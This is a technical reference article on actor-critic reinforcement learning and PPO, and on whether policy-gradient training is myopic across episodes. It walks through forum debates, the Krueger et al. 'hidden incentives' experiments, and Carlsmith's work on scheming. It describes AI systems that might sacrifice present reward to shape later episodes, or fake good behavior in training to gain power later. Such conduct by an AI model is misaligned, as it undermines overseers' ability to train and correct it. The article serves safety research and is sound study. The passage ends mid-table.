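# Actor-critic methods and the claim that policy-gradient training is myopic across episodes

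## The claim, and the two things "myopia" can mean

Actor-critic methods are a family of algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. They train an actor, which chooses what to do, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Developers have used the best-known of these methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO), on video games, robots and language models.

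Researchers in AI safety often describe the simpler policy-gradient methods behind actor-critic algorithms as myopic, because these methods reinforce whatever raises reward in the current episode and give no credit for effects on later episodes. Methods that learn from their own value estimates, especially Q-learning, have the opposite reputation. Actor-critic algorithms combine a policy gradient with a value estimate, so it isn't obvious which reputation they deserve.

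### States, rewards and episodes

At each step the program, or agent, observes the state s of its environment, takes an action a, and receives a reward r, a number that scores the step. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and training changes θ to increase reward.

Designers usually divide this stream of experience into episodes. An episode is a stretch of interaction whose rewards count together in judging the actions within it, such as one game of chess, one attempt at a maths problem, or one working day of a delivery robot. The total reward in an episode is called the return. Demski (2019), in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, describes an episode as a period over which we assume rewards are self-enclosed. Demski considers this a strong assumption because an animal learning about its surroundings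 can't divide its life into unrelated pieces.

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. The agent plays out a whole episode with its present policy. For the action at each step t, the algorithm adds up the rewards from that step to the episode's last step T:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

It then changes the parameters:

θ ← θ + α Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to move θ to make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ, and α is a small step size. Actions that preceded a large return become more likely. A single episode is a noisy guide because a poor action gets credit whenever the return is high for other reasons. Demski compares this to giving a chief executive a fraction of the quarter's earnings without knowing whether it was deserved. Over many episodes, the undeserved credit and blame cancel out, leaving the useful signal.

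The other half of an actor-critic algorithm is a value function. V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s under its current policy, and Q(s,a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, separates "prediction", estimating V or Q for a fixed policy, from "control", finding the best policy. The critic does the prediction and the actor does the control.

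A critic need not wait for the episode to finish. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves V(s) towards the target r + γV(s′). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later. The second term is the critic's own estimate, standing in for rewards that nobody has observed yet, and the name for this is bootstrapping. The actor can learn from the same quantities. If r + γV(s′) comes out higher than V(s), the step went better than the critic's estimate, and the algorithm makes that action more likely. (PPO's usual formula blends many such comparisons.)

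### What the gradient of one episode leaves out

The claim about myopia concerns a derivative. Let J(θ) be the expected return of one episode. The probability of any particular episode is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of its starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. Only the policy's factors contain θ, so the derivative is

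∇J = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

which is the REINFORCE update, on average. *Is temporal discounting all you need?* (2022), a blog post on credit assignment, starts from the same kind of finite sum, which ends at step T. Nothing that happens after T appears anywhere in the expression.

The starting state deserves a second look, because the derivation takes its distribution as given. Suppose instead that one episode leaves something behind that shapes the next. Write G(1) and G(2) for the two returns, and S(1) and S(2) for the sums of the ∇log π terms in each episode. If the policy stays the same throughout, the gradient of the combined return is

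E[G(1)S(1)] + E[G(2)S(2)] + E[G(2)S(1)]

Running REINFORCE one episode at a time gives the first two terms but omits the third, which credits actions in the first episode with the reward of the second. The claim of myopia is only that this term is missing. A fourth term, which would credit later actions with earlier rewards, averages to zero.

The delivery robot can spend the last few minutes of each day plugging itself in. This loses it 1 unit of reward in missed deliveries, but a full battery earns it 10 extra units the next day. A robot that always plugs in earns 9 more units a day than one that never does. But if each day is an episode, a day when the robot plugs in has a return 1 unit lower than an otherwise identical day when it doesn't. The battery's charge that morning changes the day's return by the same amount whatever the robot does that evening, so it adds noise to the comparison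 but doesn't favor either choice. REINFORCE therefore makes plugging in increasingly rare, until the robot starts every morning with a low battery.

### Two kinds of myopia

The robot's training is myopic across episodes, meaning that an action gets no credit for rewards in later episodes. People also use the word in a narrower sense: training is myopic within the episode when an action gets no credit for later rewards in the same episode. The robot's training would be myopic in this sense if its designers set γ to 0, so that only the immediate reward counted. The robot would then never learn to drive to the depot in the morning to fetch parcels, because the drive itself earns no reward and the parcels earn theirs only at noon.

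These two properties are independent. A chess program that learns from the results of whole games gets credit at move 10 for a checkmate at move 50. It can plan forty moves ahead without taking the next game into account, and its training would not reward it for wearing an opponent down before a rematch. The reverse combination is contrived but coherent. Suppose a recommendation system treats each visit by a user as an episode, and its designers score each suggestion only on whether the user clicks and whether they come back next week. Training then rewards the system for its effect on later episodes but not for its effect on the rest of the current one.

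In a learner that bootstraps from the one-step target, setting γ to 0 removes V(s′) from the target, along with anything V might have learned from later episodes. For these algorithms, full myopia within the episode therefore implies myopia across episodes, but not the reverse.

Much of the research literature is about assigning credit within an episode. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the credit assignment problem as the difficulty of associating actions with their long-term consequences. It remains a problem for language models, which often receive a single score at the end of a long answer. Zhang (2026) gathered 69 papers on it from January 2024 to July 2026, and observes that such a score reveals little about which token, reasoning step or tool call caused the outcome. Even a perfect solution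 would not settle the cross-episode question, because a method could trace a reward to exactly the right word without considering anything after the end of the answer.

### Two routes to a later episode

An action can affect later episodes in two quite different ways.

The first is persistent state, meaning anything in the environment that one episode changes and that carries over to the next. Examples include the robot's battery, a file that a coding agent leaves on a disk, and an opinion that a chatbot has changed in a user who will return tomorrow.

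The second route is through the learner. The agent's actions in one episode become training data, the data changes θ, and a slightly different policy plays the next episode. This route exists even if the environment resets perfectly. For example, an agent that never tries some action never receives the update that would have made the action more common. The three-term gradient above doesn't cover this route because it holds the policy fixed across both episodes. Including it would require differentiating through the training update.

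A critic affects some of these routes much more than others, because its estimate can depend only on its inputs. Those inputs are usually a description of the environment's state or, for a language model, the text so far.

Suppose the robot's battery gauge is among the inputs and the critic's training target continues from one day into the next. The critic will learn to value a charged robot at nightfall about 10 units more than a flat one, if γ is close to 1. Plugging in still reduces immediate reward by 1 unit, but it now raises V(s′) by about 10, so the net effect changes from −1 to about +9 and the actor learns to plug in. Reward from a later episode has influenced an action in an earlier one, and the actor's update rule is still a policy gradient.

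Both suppositions matter. If the gauge is hidden, the critic receives the same input for charged and flat robots and gives them the same estimate, which cancels out in the comparison. The value after an episode's true end is also usually set to zero, which removes V(s′) at the step where it would have made the difference, though not all implementations do this.

But the learner's own parameters aren't ordinarily among the critic's inputs, so two robots in the same spot with the same charge get the same V, even if tonight's update is about to make one of them much better at its job. The critic's estimates do rise as the policy improves over weeks of training, but they rise for states, regardless of which action led there, so no action gets particular credit for having improved the learner. An exception would arise if the environment carried a trace of the policy, such as an opponent that had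 adapted to the agent's habits, because the second route would then have become the first.

### Where the question came from

The argument took shape on internet forums in the autumn of 2019, starting with systems that only answer questions. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, examined a proposal for making such "oracles" safe. The designers would score the oracle only on a random subset of questions and keep its answers to those questions isolated until they had scored them. This was meant to prevent self-confirming predictions, such as a forecast of a falling share price that comes true because everyone believes it. But the scheme needs an oracle that minimizes only its error on the current question. An oracle that also minimized its error on later questions could use the answers that people do read to make those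 questions easier.

In the comments, a user named Ofer described a learning algorithm that would produce that kind of foresight. After each episode, the algorithm leaves the model unchanged if it succeeded and randomizes all its parameters if it failed. Each update depends only on the current episode's result, but if the algorithm runs long enough, the model that remains will be one that succeeds in every future episode, including by arranging for those episodes to go well.

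Dai replied that online gradient descent should behave differently because it adjusts the model after each episode using that episode's error, so the gradient should lead away from parameters that sacrifice the current episode for later ones. Ofer accepted this but maintained in the thread that the argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms. That November, Ofer added a note withdrawing the argument as it applied to common practical algorithms.

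Paul Christiano, also writing in Dai's thread, argued that Ofer's algorithm wasn't really episodic, since it optimizes total performance. He suggested asking whether an algorithm is more likely to produce a policy if that policy has a given property. The randomizing algorithm clearly favors policies that secure high reward in future episodes, because only those policies last. He saw no obvious mechanism by which normal reinforcement learning would favor them. When Dai asked whether anyone had proved this, Christiano answered that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, to optimizing per-episode reward.

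Christiano gave no proof or reference, and he did not distinguish algorithms with a critic from those without. He did mention treating an episode's initial conditions as fixed when he described what he meant by an episodic algorithm, and this assumption removes the third term from the gradient. REINFORCE builds in this assumption, but for a bootstrapping algorithm it holds only if the training target stops at the episode boundary, so his answer is least secure for actor-critic methods.

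In the same thread, Evan Hubinger raised a separate problem, which he called "non-myopia", and described two ways it could arise. Population-based training, which runs many copies of a model and keeps the better performers, can reward performance across episodes, in which case the fault lies in the training objective. Ordinary training might also produce a model that optimizes for later episodes because such models are simpler or easier to find. Dai doubted this, arguing that gradient descent would keep turning down whatever parameters made the model farsighted. Hubinger answered that the discount factor applies between steps but not between episodes, so an agent that had learned to look ahead might keep doing so past an artificial episode boundary. Dai then asked why one shouldn't also set the per-step discount factor to zero, making the agent myopic within episodes to guard against non-myopia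 across them.

Hubinger points out that the gradient pushes against farsightedness only where farsightedness lowers an episode's reward during training. If a model never gets the chance to give up reward in one episode for reward in a later one, training doesn't penalize its disposition to do so. The claim about policy gradients is therefore about what training reinforces, and it can be true of a training run that still produces a farsighted model.

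Demski (2019) discusses this mechanism in *Partial Agency*, using the example of a neural network that could give a slightly worse answer to one question to make a later question much easier. The large gain on the later question strengthens the parts of the network that exploit the easy question, but not the parts that made it easy, which took a small loss. If the same parts do both jobs, the later gain outweighs the earlier loss. Demski thinks this arrangement is fragile, since other parts of the network can exploit the easy question equally well without taking the loss, and will tend to crowd it out.

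*The Credit Assignment Problem* introduced actor-critic learning to the discussion by name. Demski presents it as a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need episodes, because the critic estimates all future discounted reward and the actor can learn from any change in that estimate. A commenter objected that REINFORCE learns perfectly well without a critic. Demski replied by citing the standard textbook, where Sutton and Barto write that REINFORCE is well defined only for the episodic case because it updates only after an episode ends. With an endless episode, it would never learn.

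The commenter then proposed a version without episodes. Each time a reward arrives, the method reinforces every action so far, giving less weight to older actions. The commenter had little confidence in the theory and doubted that anything interesting could be proved about it, but thought the same of actor-critic methods without episodes. Demski at first took the shrinking weights for a crude built-in guess about which actions cause which rewards. Demski later came to see them as a true discount, which specifies how much distant rewards matter, and called the proposal a plausible counterexample to the essay's view that learning to act requires learning to predict. A revised version of the essay adds the suspicion that the method still needs an environment where the same situations keep recurring.

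If the parameters are held fixed, the updates in the commenter's proposal add up to exactly those of REINFORCE with a discounted return that continues past every episode boundary. If the delivery robot is trained this way with γ at 0.99, and the extra 10 units arrive fifty steps after it plugs in, they count for about 6 units. That outweighs the 1 unit it loses by plugging in, so the robot learns to charge its battery without a critic. Myopia across episodes therefore comes from cutting off the sum of rewards at the boundary, and a policy gradient without that cutoff doesn't have it. Discounting still imposes a gentler limit, because at the same γ a reward 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of its full value. Demski calls this gradual discounting a "soft" episode boundary.

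## A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past: REINFORCE and Q-learning

Christiano offered no proof that ordinary reinforcement learning ignores later episodes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested a version of the claim experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They asked when a learning algorithm will change its own future inputs to do better. Their running example is a news site's recommender, scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

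In their terms, an incentive is "hidden" from a learner that behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and "revealed" to one that would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training. Changing the algorithm can reveal an incentive even when the reward stays the same. They built very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which algorithms do this.

### The game

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action. The reward in round t is 1 if the previous action was to cooperate, minus 1/2 if the present action is to cooperate, minus a further 1/2 in every case:

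| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 1/2 (in either row) and raises the next round's reward by 1 (in either column). An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −1/2. The delivery robot faced the same kind of tradeoff with its battery.

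The agent can't observe its last action. Its whole policy is a single number θ, which a squashing function turns into a probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so an agent that learns as they intended will defect. An agent that cooperates fails the test, because it is acting on an incentive that setting γ to 0 was supposed to hide.

This setup doesn't separate myopia across episodes from myopia within an episode. Play is one unbroken stream, and the discount factor cuts off credit after every step, so the test concerns the first kind if each round counts as an episode and the second if the whole run does. The distinction matters because a learner that counts discounted future reward values cooperation at γ − 1/2, so it should cooperate whenever γ is above 1/2. Passing the test at γ = 0 is weak evidence of what the same algorithm would do at an episode boundary with γ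 near 1, the usual setting for PPO.

### REINFORCE defects until something selects among learners

Plain REINFORCE passed, almost always learning to defect. At γ = 0 it multiplies ∇log π(aₜ) by the present reward alone. Part of that reward depends on the previous action, but the agent draws its present action from its current policy without knowing the previous one, so the two actions are independent given that policy. Previous cooperation raises the reward for both choices by the same amount, so its effect averages out of the update, as the robot's morning charge did. Cooperating now still lowers the present reward by 1/2, so the average update pushes towards defection from any starting point.

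Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which Hubinger had named in 2019 as a possible source of non-myopia, to the same REINFORCE learner. Every T steps, this method replaces the worst-performing fifth of its learners with copies of the best-performing fifth, including their parameters, and then randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. They measured performance by the reward in the last round of each interval.

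With this outer loop, the agents often learned to cooperate. They cooperated more when the population was larger and selection was more frequent. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent selection gives that learner more chances to spread.

One explanation is the outer loop's longer timescale. When selection happens only every ten rounds, a learner that cooperated in round 9 has collected the benefit by round 10. But cooperation also appeared at T = 1, when selection followed every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also acted on a correlation: a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a round ago, so its present reward tends to be higher.

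They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and do no learning of their own. One switches to defecting and gets 1/2 while the others get 0, so selection replaces a second agent with a copy of it. In the next round the copy gets 1/2, because its own last round was cooperative, but the original defector gets −1/2. The original now has the lowest reward of the five, so selection overwrites it with its own copy and leaves the three cooperators unchanged. If we carry the example one round further, both defectors get −1/2 while the cooperators get 0, and selection begins to turn the defectors back into cooperators.

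Two control experiments separated the explanations. In one, REINFORCE served as the outer loop and maximized the summed reward over T rounds. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, so a longer timescale alone is enough to produce it. The other control was Q-learning without an outer loop or a longer timescale, so it could exploit only the correlation.

The population effect also appears outside games. Krueger and colleagues built a prediction task with two random targets, both averaging zero, so the best forecast of each is 0. Forecasting more than 0.5 for one target removes all the variance from the other in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the later problem easier. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent didn't do this, while those under population-based training often did.

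### A Q-learner that doesn't look ahead

Q-learning keeps estimates of Q(s,a) and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Its usual target is r + γ max Q(s′,a′), which bootstraps from the highest estimate in the next state. At γ = 0 the target is just r.

Since the agent observes nothing, it keeps only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Each is the plain average of all the rewards the agent has received after taking that action. In one round out of ten, the agent ignores the estimates and picks an action at random.

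In 10 of 30 runs, this agent learned to cooperate most of the time. In the cooperating runs that Krueger and colleagues plot in their main text, the cooperation rate stayed around 80 to 90%. The behavior persisted when runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though the researchers had no proof that it would last forever.

The result depended on how the agent was initialized. Krueger and colleagues gave it one artificial memory, of defecting after a defection and receiving −1/2, and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without an initialization of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that Q-learning can fail the test, but it doesn't measure how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

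A short run makes the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose that the estimate for cooperating starts at 0 and that the agent first explores in round 10:

| Round | Last action | Present action | Reward | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1–9 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 10 | Cooperate | Defect (exploring) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
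| 11 | Defect | Defect (breaking a tie) | −1/2 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 12 | Defect | Cooperate | −1 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| 13 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 0 | −0.09 | −0.17 |

In rounds 10 and 11, defecting earned 1/2 more than cooperating would have earned in the same round. The reward in round 11 was low only because the agent had defected in round 10, but it still counts toward the average for defecting. The agent returns to cooperating and receives a penalty of 1 in round 12, but the average for cooperating stays higher than the average for defecting because it includes nine earlier rounds of cooperation. The next exploratory defection will raise the estimate for defecting again. If the agent then defects for a while, repeated rewards of −1/2 will bring the estimate back down.

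The agent never credits an action with the reward of a later round. But its averages pool data from periods when it mostly cooperated and periods when it mostly defected. In the pooled data, cooperative actions tend to follow cooperative actions, so cooperating appears to bring the good rewards that earlier cooperation caused. The final estimates support this explanation. In the cooperating runs, the estimated values of both actions settled at about −0.07. Given the rewards in the game, this implies that about 93% of the cooperative rounds followed a cooperative round, compared with 43% of the defecting ones. That gap of 50 percentage points adds 1/2 to the apparent value of cooperating, which exactly offsets the reward the agent loses by cooperating.

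### How much correlation it takes

Krueger and colleagues describe this effect without giving a formula for its size. The following is this reference's own calculation. Divide the agent's history into periods, and let p be the probability of cooperating in each period. Write m for the mean of p over all the data and Var(p) for its variance. Within a period the policy is constant, so the present and previous actions are independent, and both are cooperative with probability p². Ignoring the few rounds in which the policy changes,

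P(cooperated last | cooperates now) = E[p²]/m = m + Var(p)/m

P(cooperated last | defects now) = (m − E[p²])/(1 − m) = m − Var(p)/(1 − m)

Having cooperated last round is worth 1, and cooperating now costs 1/2. The apparent benefit of cooperating, meaning the difference between the two averages in the pooled data, is therefore

−1/2 + Var(p)/(m(1 − m))

If the policy never changes, the variance is zero and the apparent effect of cooperating is −1/2, which is correct. Equal amounts of data from a period at p = 0.95 and a period at p = 0.05 give +0.31, so cooperating looks clearly better. Equal amounts from p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 give −0.46, which is close to the true value. With two equal periods placed evenly around one half, the sign changes when the rates are about 0.85 and 0.15. Mild drift is therefore not enough to make cooperating look better; the policy has to swing between near-opposite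 behaviors.

Q-learning is prone to such swings because it switches abruptly whenever one estimate overtakes the other. An agent that explores in a tenth of its rounds has only two policies here, cooperating 95% of the time or 5% of the time. According to the formula, the two estimates are equal when the agent has spent about 94% of its history in the cooperative mode. Above that share, defecting looks better, so the agent defects until the share falls below it and cooperating looks better again. At the balance point, the agent cooperates in 89% of rounds and both estimates are about −0.05, close to the reported 80 to 90% and −0.07.

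The calculation doesn't explain why the agent needed a favorable start. The reason may lie in the rounds it leaves out. Early in training, a single reward can reverse the ranking of the two actions, and an agent that keeps switching often takes a different action from its last one.

REINFORCE avoids this error because its updates never compare the rewards of a cooperative period with those of a defecting one. It uses each round once, under the policy that produced it, and then discards it, so the correlation does not affect its updates.

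A Q-learner could also avoid this failure by observing its last action. It would then keep a separate estimate for each row of the payoff table, and defecting is better by 1/2 in both rows. So the failure requires both a hidden consequence of past behavior and estimates that mix different policies. Those conditions can also arise for critics that learn action values from stored experience, and for pricing algorithms that learn while competing with one another.

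The result gives little support to the idea that value-based methods account for reward beyond the current episode because they learn from their own estimates. This Q-learner had no estimate of future reward to learn from. An actor-critic algorithm with γ above 0 does have one, but this experiment does not test whether such an algorithm credits earlier actions for later reward.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a more general result about such settings. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that when the rewards or next states depend directly on the agent's policy, value-based learners can't converge to a policy unless it is "ratifiable". Roughly, a ratifiable policy still looks best by the value estimates that result from following it.

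Steady cooperation isn't ratifiable in the past-self game. An agent that held to it would soon find that its occasional defections earned 1/2 more. This fits the behavior of the cooperating Q-learners, which kept slipping into defection and back. Their two estimates stayed almost tied, and cooperation lasted only because neither estimate could stay ahead.

### Swapping the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and rotates them among the copies between rounds. An agent that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner acts in that copy next.

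With context swapping, no Q-learning run ended in mostly cooperative behavior. The previous action in each copy was taken by a different learner, whose shifts between cooperation and defection needn't match the agent's own, so the correlation in the pooled data disappears.

Another reason swapping works on population-based training is that selection compares learners with one another, and a cooperator now raises a rival's reward. Cooperation fell to near the level of plain REINFORCE in most conditions, but with ten learners and selection after every round, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

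Context swapping didn't help in a more realistic setting. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty recommenders trained with population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, became accurate sooner than recommenders trained without selection, but also changed both the audience and its interests faster. This extra drift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. At lower accuracy, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. Context swapping made no noticeable difference to the drift. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable for this setting because the copies of the environment become different from one another, and a recommender that suits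 one audience may not suit the next.

### What later work made of the test

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might fake good behavior in training to gain power later. It uses these results to distinguish two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit the designers have in mind, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training pressures a model to optimize. In Carlsmith's version of the game, an agent can take 1 unit of reward today or give 10 units to tomorrow's agent.

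Carlsmith takes the policy-gradient result as evidence that training needn't reinforce the habit of making this sacrifice, even though agents that make it end up with more reward overall. He warns that it is easy to assume otherwise, and describes his own understanding as hazy. But he also cautions, based on the Q-learning and population results, that designers can't assume the incentivized episode is as short as the one they had in mind. He adds that selection among whole agents may exert much weaker pressure than the gradient does.

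Q-learning is an awkward case for this definition. The reward for cooperating arrives one round late, and the agent credits it to whatever action it takes in that later round. If it cooperates again, training strengthens cooperation through cooperation's later effects, even though no individual act of cooperation received credit for its own later effects.

A capable model might reason its way to cooperation from the same correlation between past and present actions that affects the Q-learner. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, imagines a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it. But it might reason that its predecessor thought the same way, so if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it avoids the penalty of 10.

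Philosophers would call the argument evidential, because it treats a choice as evidence about something that the choice can't affect. Causal decision theory, which considers only a choice's effects, recommends pressing the button.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) extends the worry to language models, which developers commonly train to predict only the next token. If such a model came to cooperate with its future copies for similar reasons, it might predict the present text a little worse to make later texts more predictable. The paper cites Krueger and colleagues' tests as a model of this trade-off, but presents the idea as a possibility and reports no experiment that shows it happening.

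Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organization, argues that reinforcement learning would remove such a disposition. A model that seeks reward but cooperates across episodes on evidential grounds is willing to give up some reward in the current episode, which training would penalize. The REINFORCE result supports this argument when the model faces such a choice during training. It doesn't cover a model that never had the chance to make the sacrifice, a gap Hubinger pointed out in 2019.

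The past-self test is for learning algorithms, so its results would be hard to interpret for a language model that has already been trained. The model would need a prompt explaining its goal, and it might then cooperate because the wording suggested it or because it was imitating the people in its training data. Training the model further inside the game avoids part of this problem.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment of this second kind, in a related game. Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, played against a simultaneous copy of itself instead of its past self. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other got −1. The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average points against the other 15. They reinforced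 answers that scored above the group's average, using Dr. GRPO, a policy-gradient method without a critic.

Under this rule a defector always outscores a cooperator from the same group by a little over 1 point. If the whole group cooperates, everyone scores the same and the update is zero, so training never reinforces shared cooperation. As in REINFORCE, the rule compares actions drawn from one policy, and whatever they have in common cancels.

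Training ran for 70 steps and pushed the model towards defection. It also changed the model's stated opinions. The model became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory, and it went from never calling cooperation with a twin irrational to doing so in 18 of 20 samples. The experimenters designed the setup to make the effect easy to observe, and they say they have no good estimate of how strong it would be when training commercial models.

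## PPO in the same game: what the critic passes on

None of the learners that Krueger and colleagues ran in the past-self game had a critic estimating future reward. PPO has one, and the game is simple enough that we can work out by hand when the critic will credit an action with reward from the next episode. This depends on how PPO computes advantages from rewards, and above all on how it handles the end of an episode.

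### One round of PPO training

REINFORCE uses each batch of experience for a single update. PPO reuses a batch several times, with a safeguard against moving the policy too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. Several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, T, and store what happened.
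2. The algorithm computes an advantage for every stored action, using the critic it already has.
3. It makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowering the rest. During the same passes, it trains the critic on the returns in the batch.
4. It discards the batch and starts again with the new policy.

In their experiments on Atari video games, eight copies played 128 steps each, and the algorithm made three passes over the resulting 1,024 steps.

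PPO has to compute the advantages before it retrains the critic. In the extreme case where the critic is trained first and fits the batch perfectly, r + γV(s′) equals V(s) at every step, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, 2015). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the iteration in the same order.

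The safeguard in step 3 is called clipping. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A )

where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 50% and turned out well. Raising its probability to 60% improves the objective, but going further gains nothing. If it turned out badly, the gain stops at 40%. Taking the minimum means that a change in the wrong direction still counts in full.

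Clipping made a large difference on seven simulated robot tasks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same method without clipping or any other limit averaged −0.39.

Clipping has little bearing on myopia. At the start of each batch, ρ is 1 and the gradient of the clipped objective is the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, while the advantages determine which actions become more likely. A later episode can therefore affect the update only through the advantages.

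### How PPO computes an advantage

PPO usually computes them by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper. The method starts with the one-step comparison between what happened and what the critic expected:

δ(t) = r(t) + γ(1 − d)V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

Here d is 1 if the episode ends at step t and 0 otherwise. The advantage adds up these comparisons, working backwards from the last step:

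A(t) = δ(t) + γλ(1 − d)A(t+1)

The factor 1 − d appears twice. In the first line, it removes the critic's estimate of what follows the episode. In the second, it stops the running sum from reaching into the next episode. Neither of the two papers by Schulman and colleagues writes this factor out, but PPO software normally includes it. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) state the convention that the factor follows from: an episode ends in a state that the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0, so the value of that state is 0.

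The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily the formula relies on observed rewards rather than the critic. An advantage can be estimated from one observed reward plus the critic's estimate of the rest, from two observed rewards plus the critic's estimate of the rest, and so on. GAE is a weighted average of these advantage estimates, in which each has λ times the weight of the one before. At λ = 0, only the first counts. At λ = 0.95, the first has a weight of 5%, and the weighted average number of observed rewards used is 20.

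### When the critic is only a baseline

At λ = 1, over a complete episode, the critic almost drops out. Each intermediate estimate enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel except the first:

A(t) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + … + γ^(T−t) r(T) − V(s(t))

(T is now the episode's last step.) This is the return that REINFORCE would use, with a discount, minus a number that doesn't depend on the action. Subtracting such a number, called a baseline, has no effect on the average update. For any state s,

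Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy and a bad one makes them noisier, but even a wildly inaccurate critic leaves their expected direction alone. Schulman and colleagues prove this in their 2015 paper. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), a study of cooperation among agents that each run PPO independently, relies on the same property.

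In this setting PPO is as myopic across episodes as REINFORCE. Some developers of language models use λ = 1, but PPO's original experiments all used λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99.

When λ is below 1, the intermediate estimates no longer cancel completely, so errors in the critic bias the update. According to the 2015 paper, setting γ below 1 biases the estimate of the total-reward gradient however good the critic is, whereas setting λ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate. Developers accept some bias to reduce noise. In the 2015 tests on balancing a pole on a cart, λ between 0.92 and 0.99 gave the best results, while λ = 0, which relies on the critic after a single step, gave too much bias.

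The critic also supplies an estimate of the rewards missing when data collection stops partway through an episode, as it often does because PPO's segments of T steps can be much shorter than an episode. Schulman and colleagues use the critic's estimate for the last state reached, discounted by the number of steps taken to get there. This estimate depends on where the agent's actions led, so the critic is more than a baseline here and affects which actions PPO reinforces, even at λ = 1.

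Bootstrapping of this kind doesn't by itself reach the next episode. The missing rewards it estimates belong to the current episode, and if the critic's training target stops at the episode's end, so does its estimate. Whether training accounts for rewards in later episodes depends on what happens at the boundary between episodes.

### Six values for one decision

The following calculation is this reference's own. Treat each round of the past-self game as a complete episode, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. Cooperating still costs 1/2 now and brings 1 in the next round. If the agent cooperates with probability p, the average update changes its log-odds of cooperating in proportion to

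p(1 − p) × (advantage of cooperating − advantage of defecting)

The sign of the difference in brackets therefore tells us which way PPO pushes the policy.

The first of two things that can vary is whether the critic receives the last action as an input. In the original game, the agent observes nothing, and a critic with the same inputs would give every round the same value. But designers sometimes give a critic information that they withhold from the actor. An "informed" critic receives the last action, and an "uninformed" one doesn't. For the informed critic, a round is worth exactly 1 more after cooperation than after defection, because the inherited reward is 1 higher and later rewards are the same on average, since the actor can't respond to an action it doesn't observe.

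The other thing that can vary is the boundary:

- With true termination, 1 − d is 0 in both formulas, so neither the critic's estimate nor the running sum crosses into the next round.
- With a bootstrapped boundary, the algorithm keeps the estimate V(s(t+1)) but still stops the running sum.
- With no cut, both continue into the next round as though the game were one long episode.

The difference between the advantages of cooperating and defecting comes out as follows:

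| Boundary | Informed critic | Uninformed critic |
|---|---|---|
| True termination | −0.50 | −0.50 |
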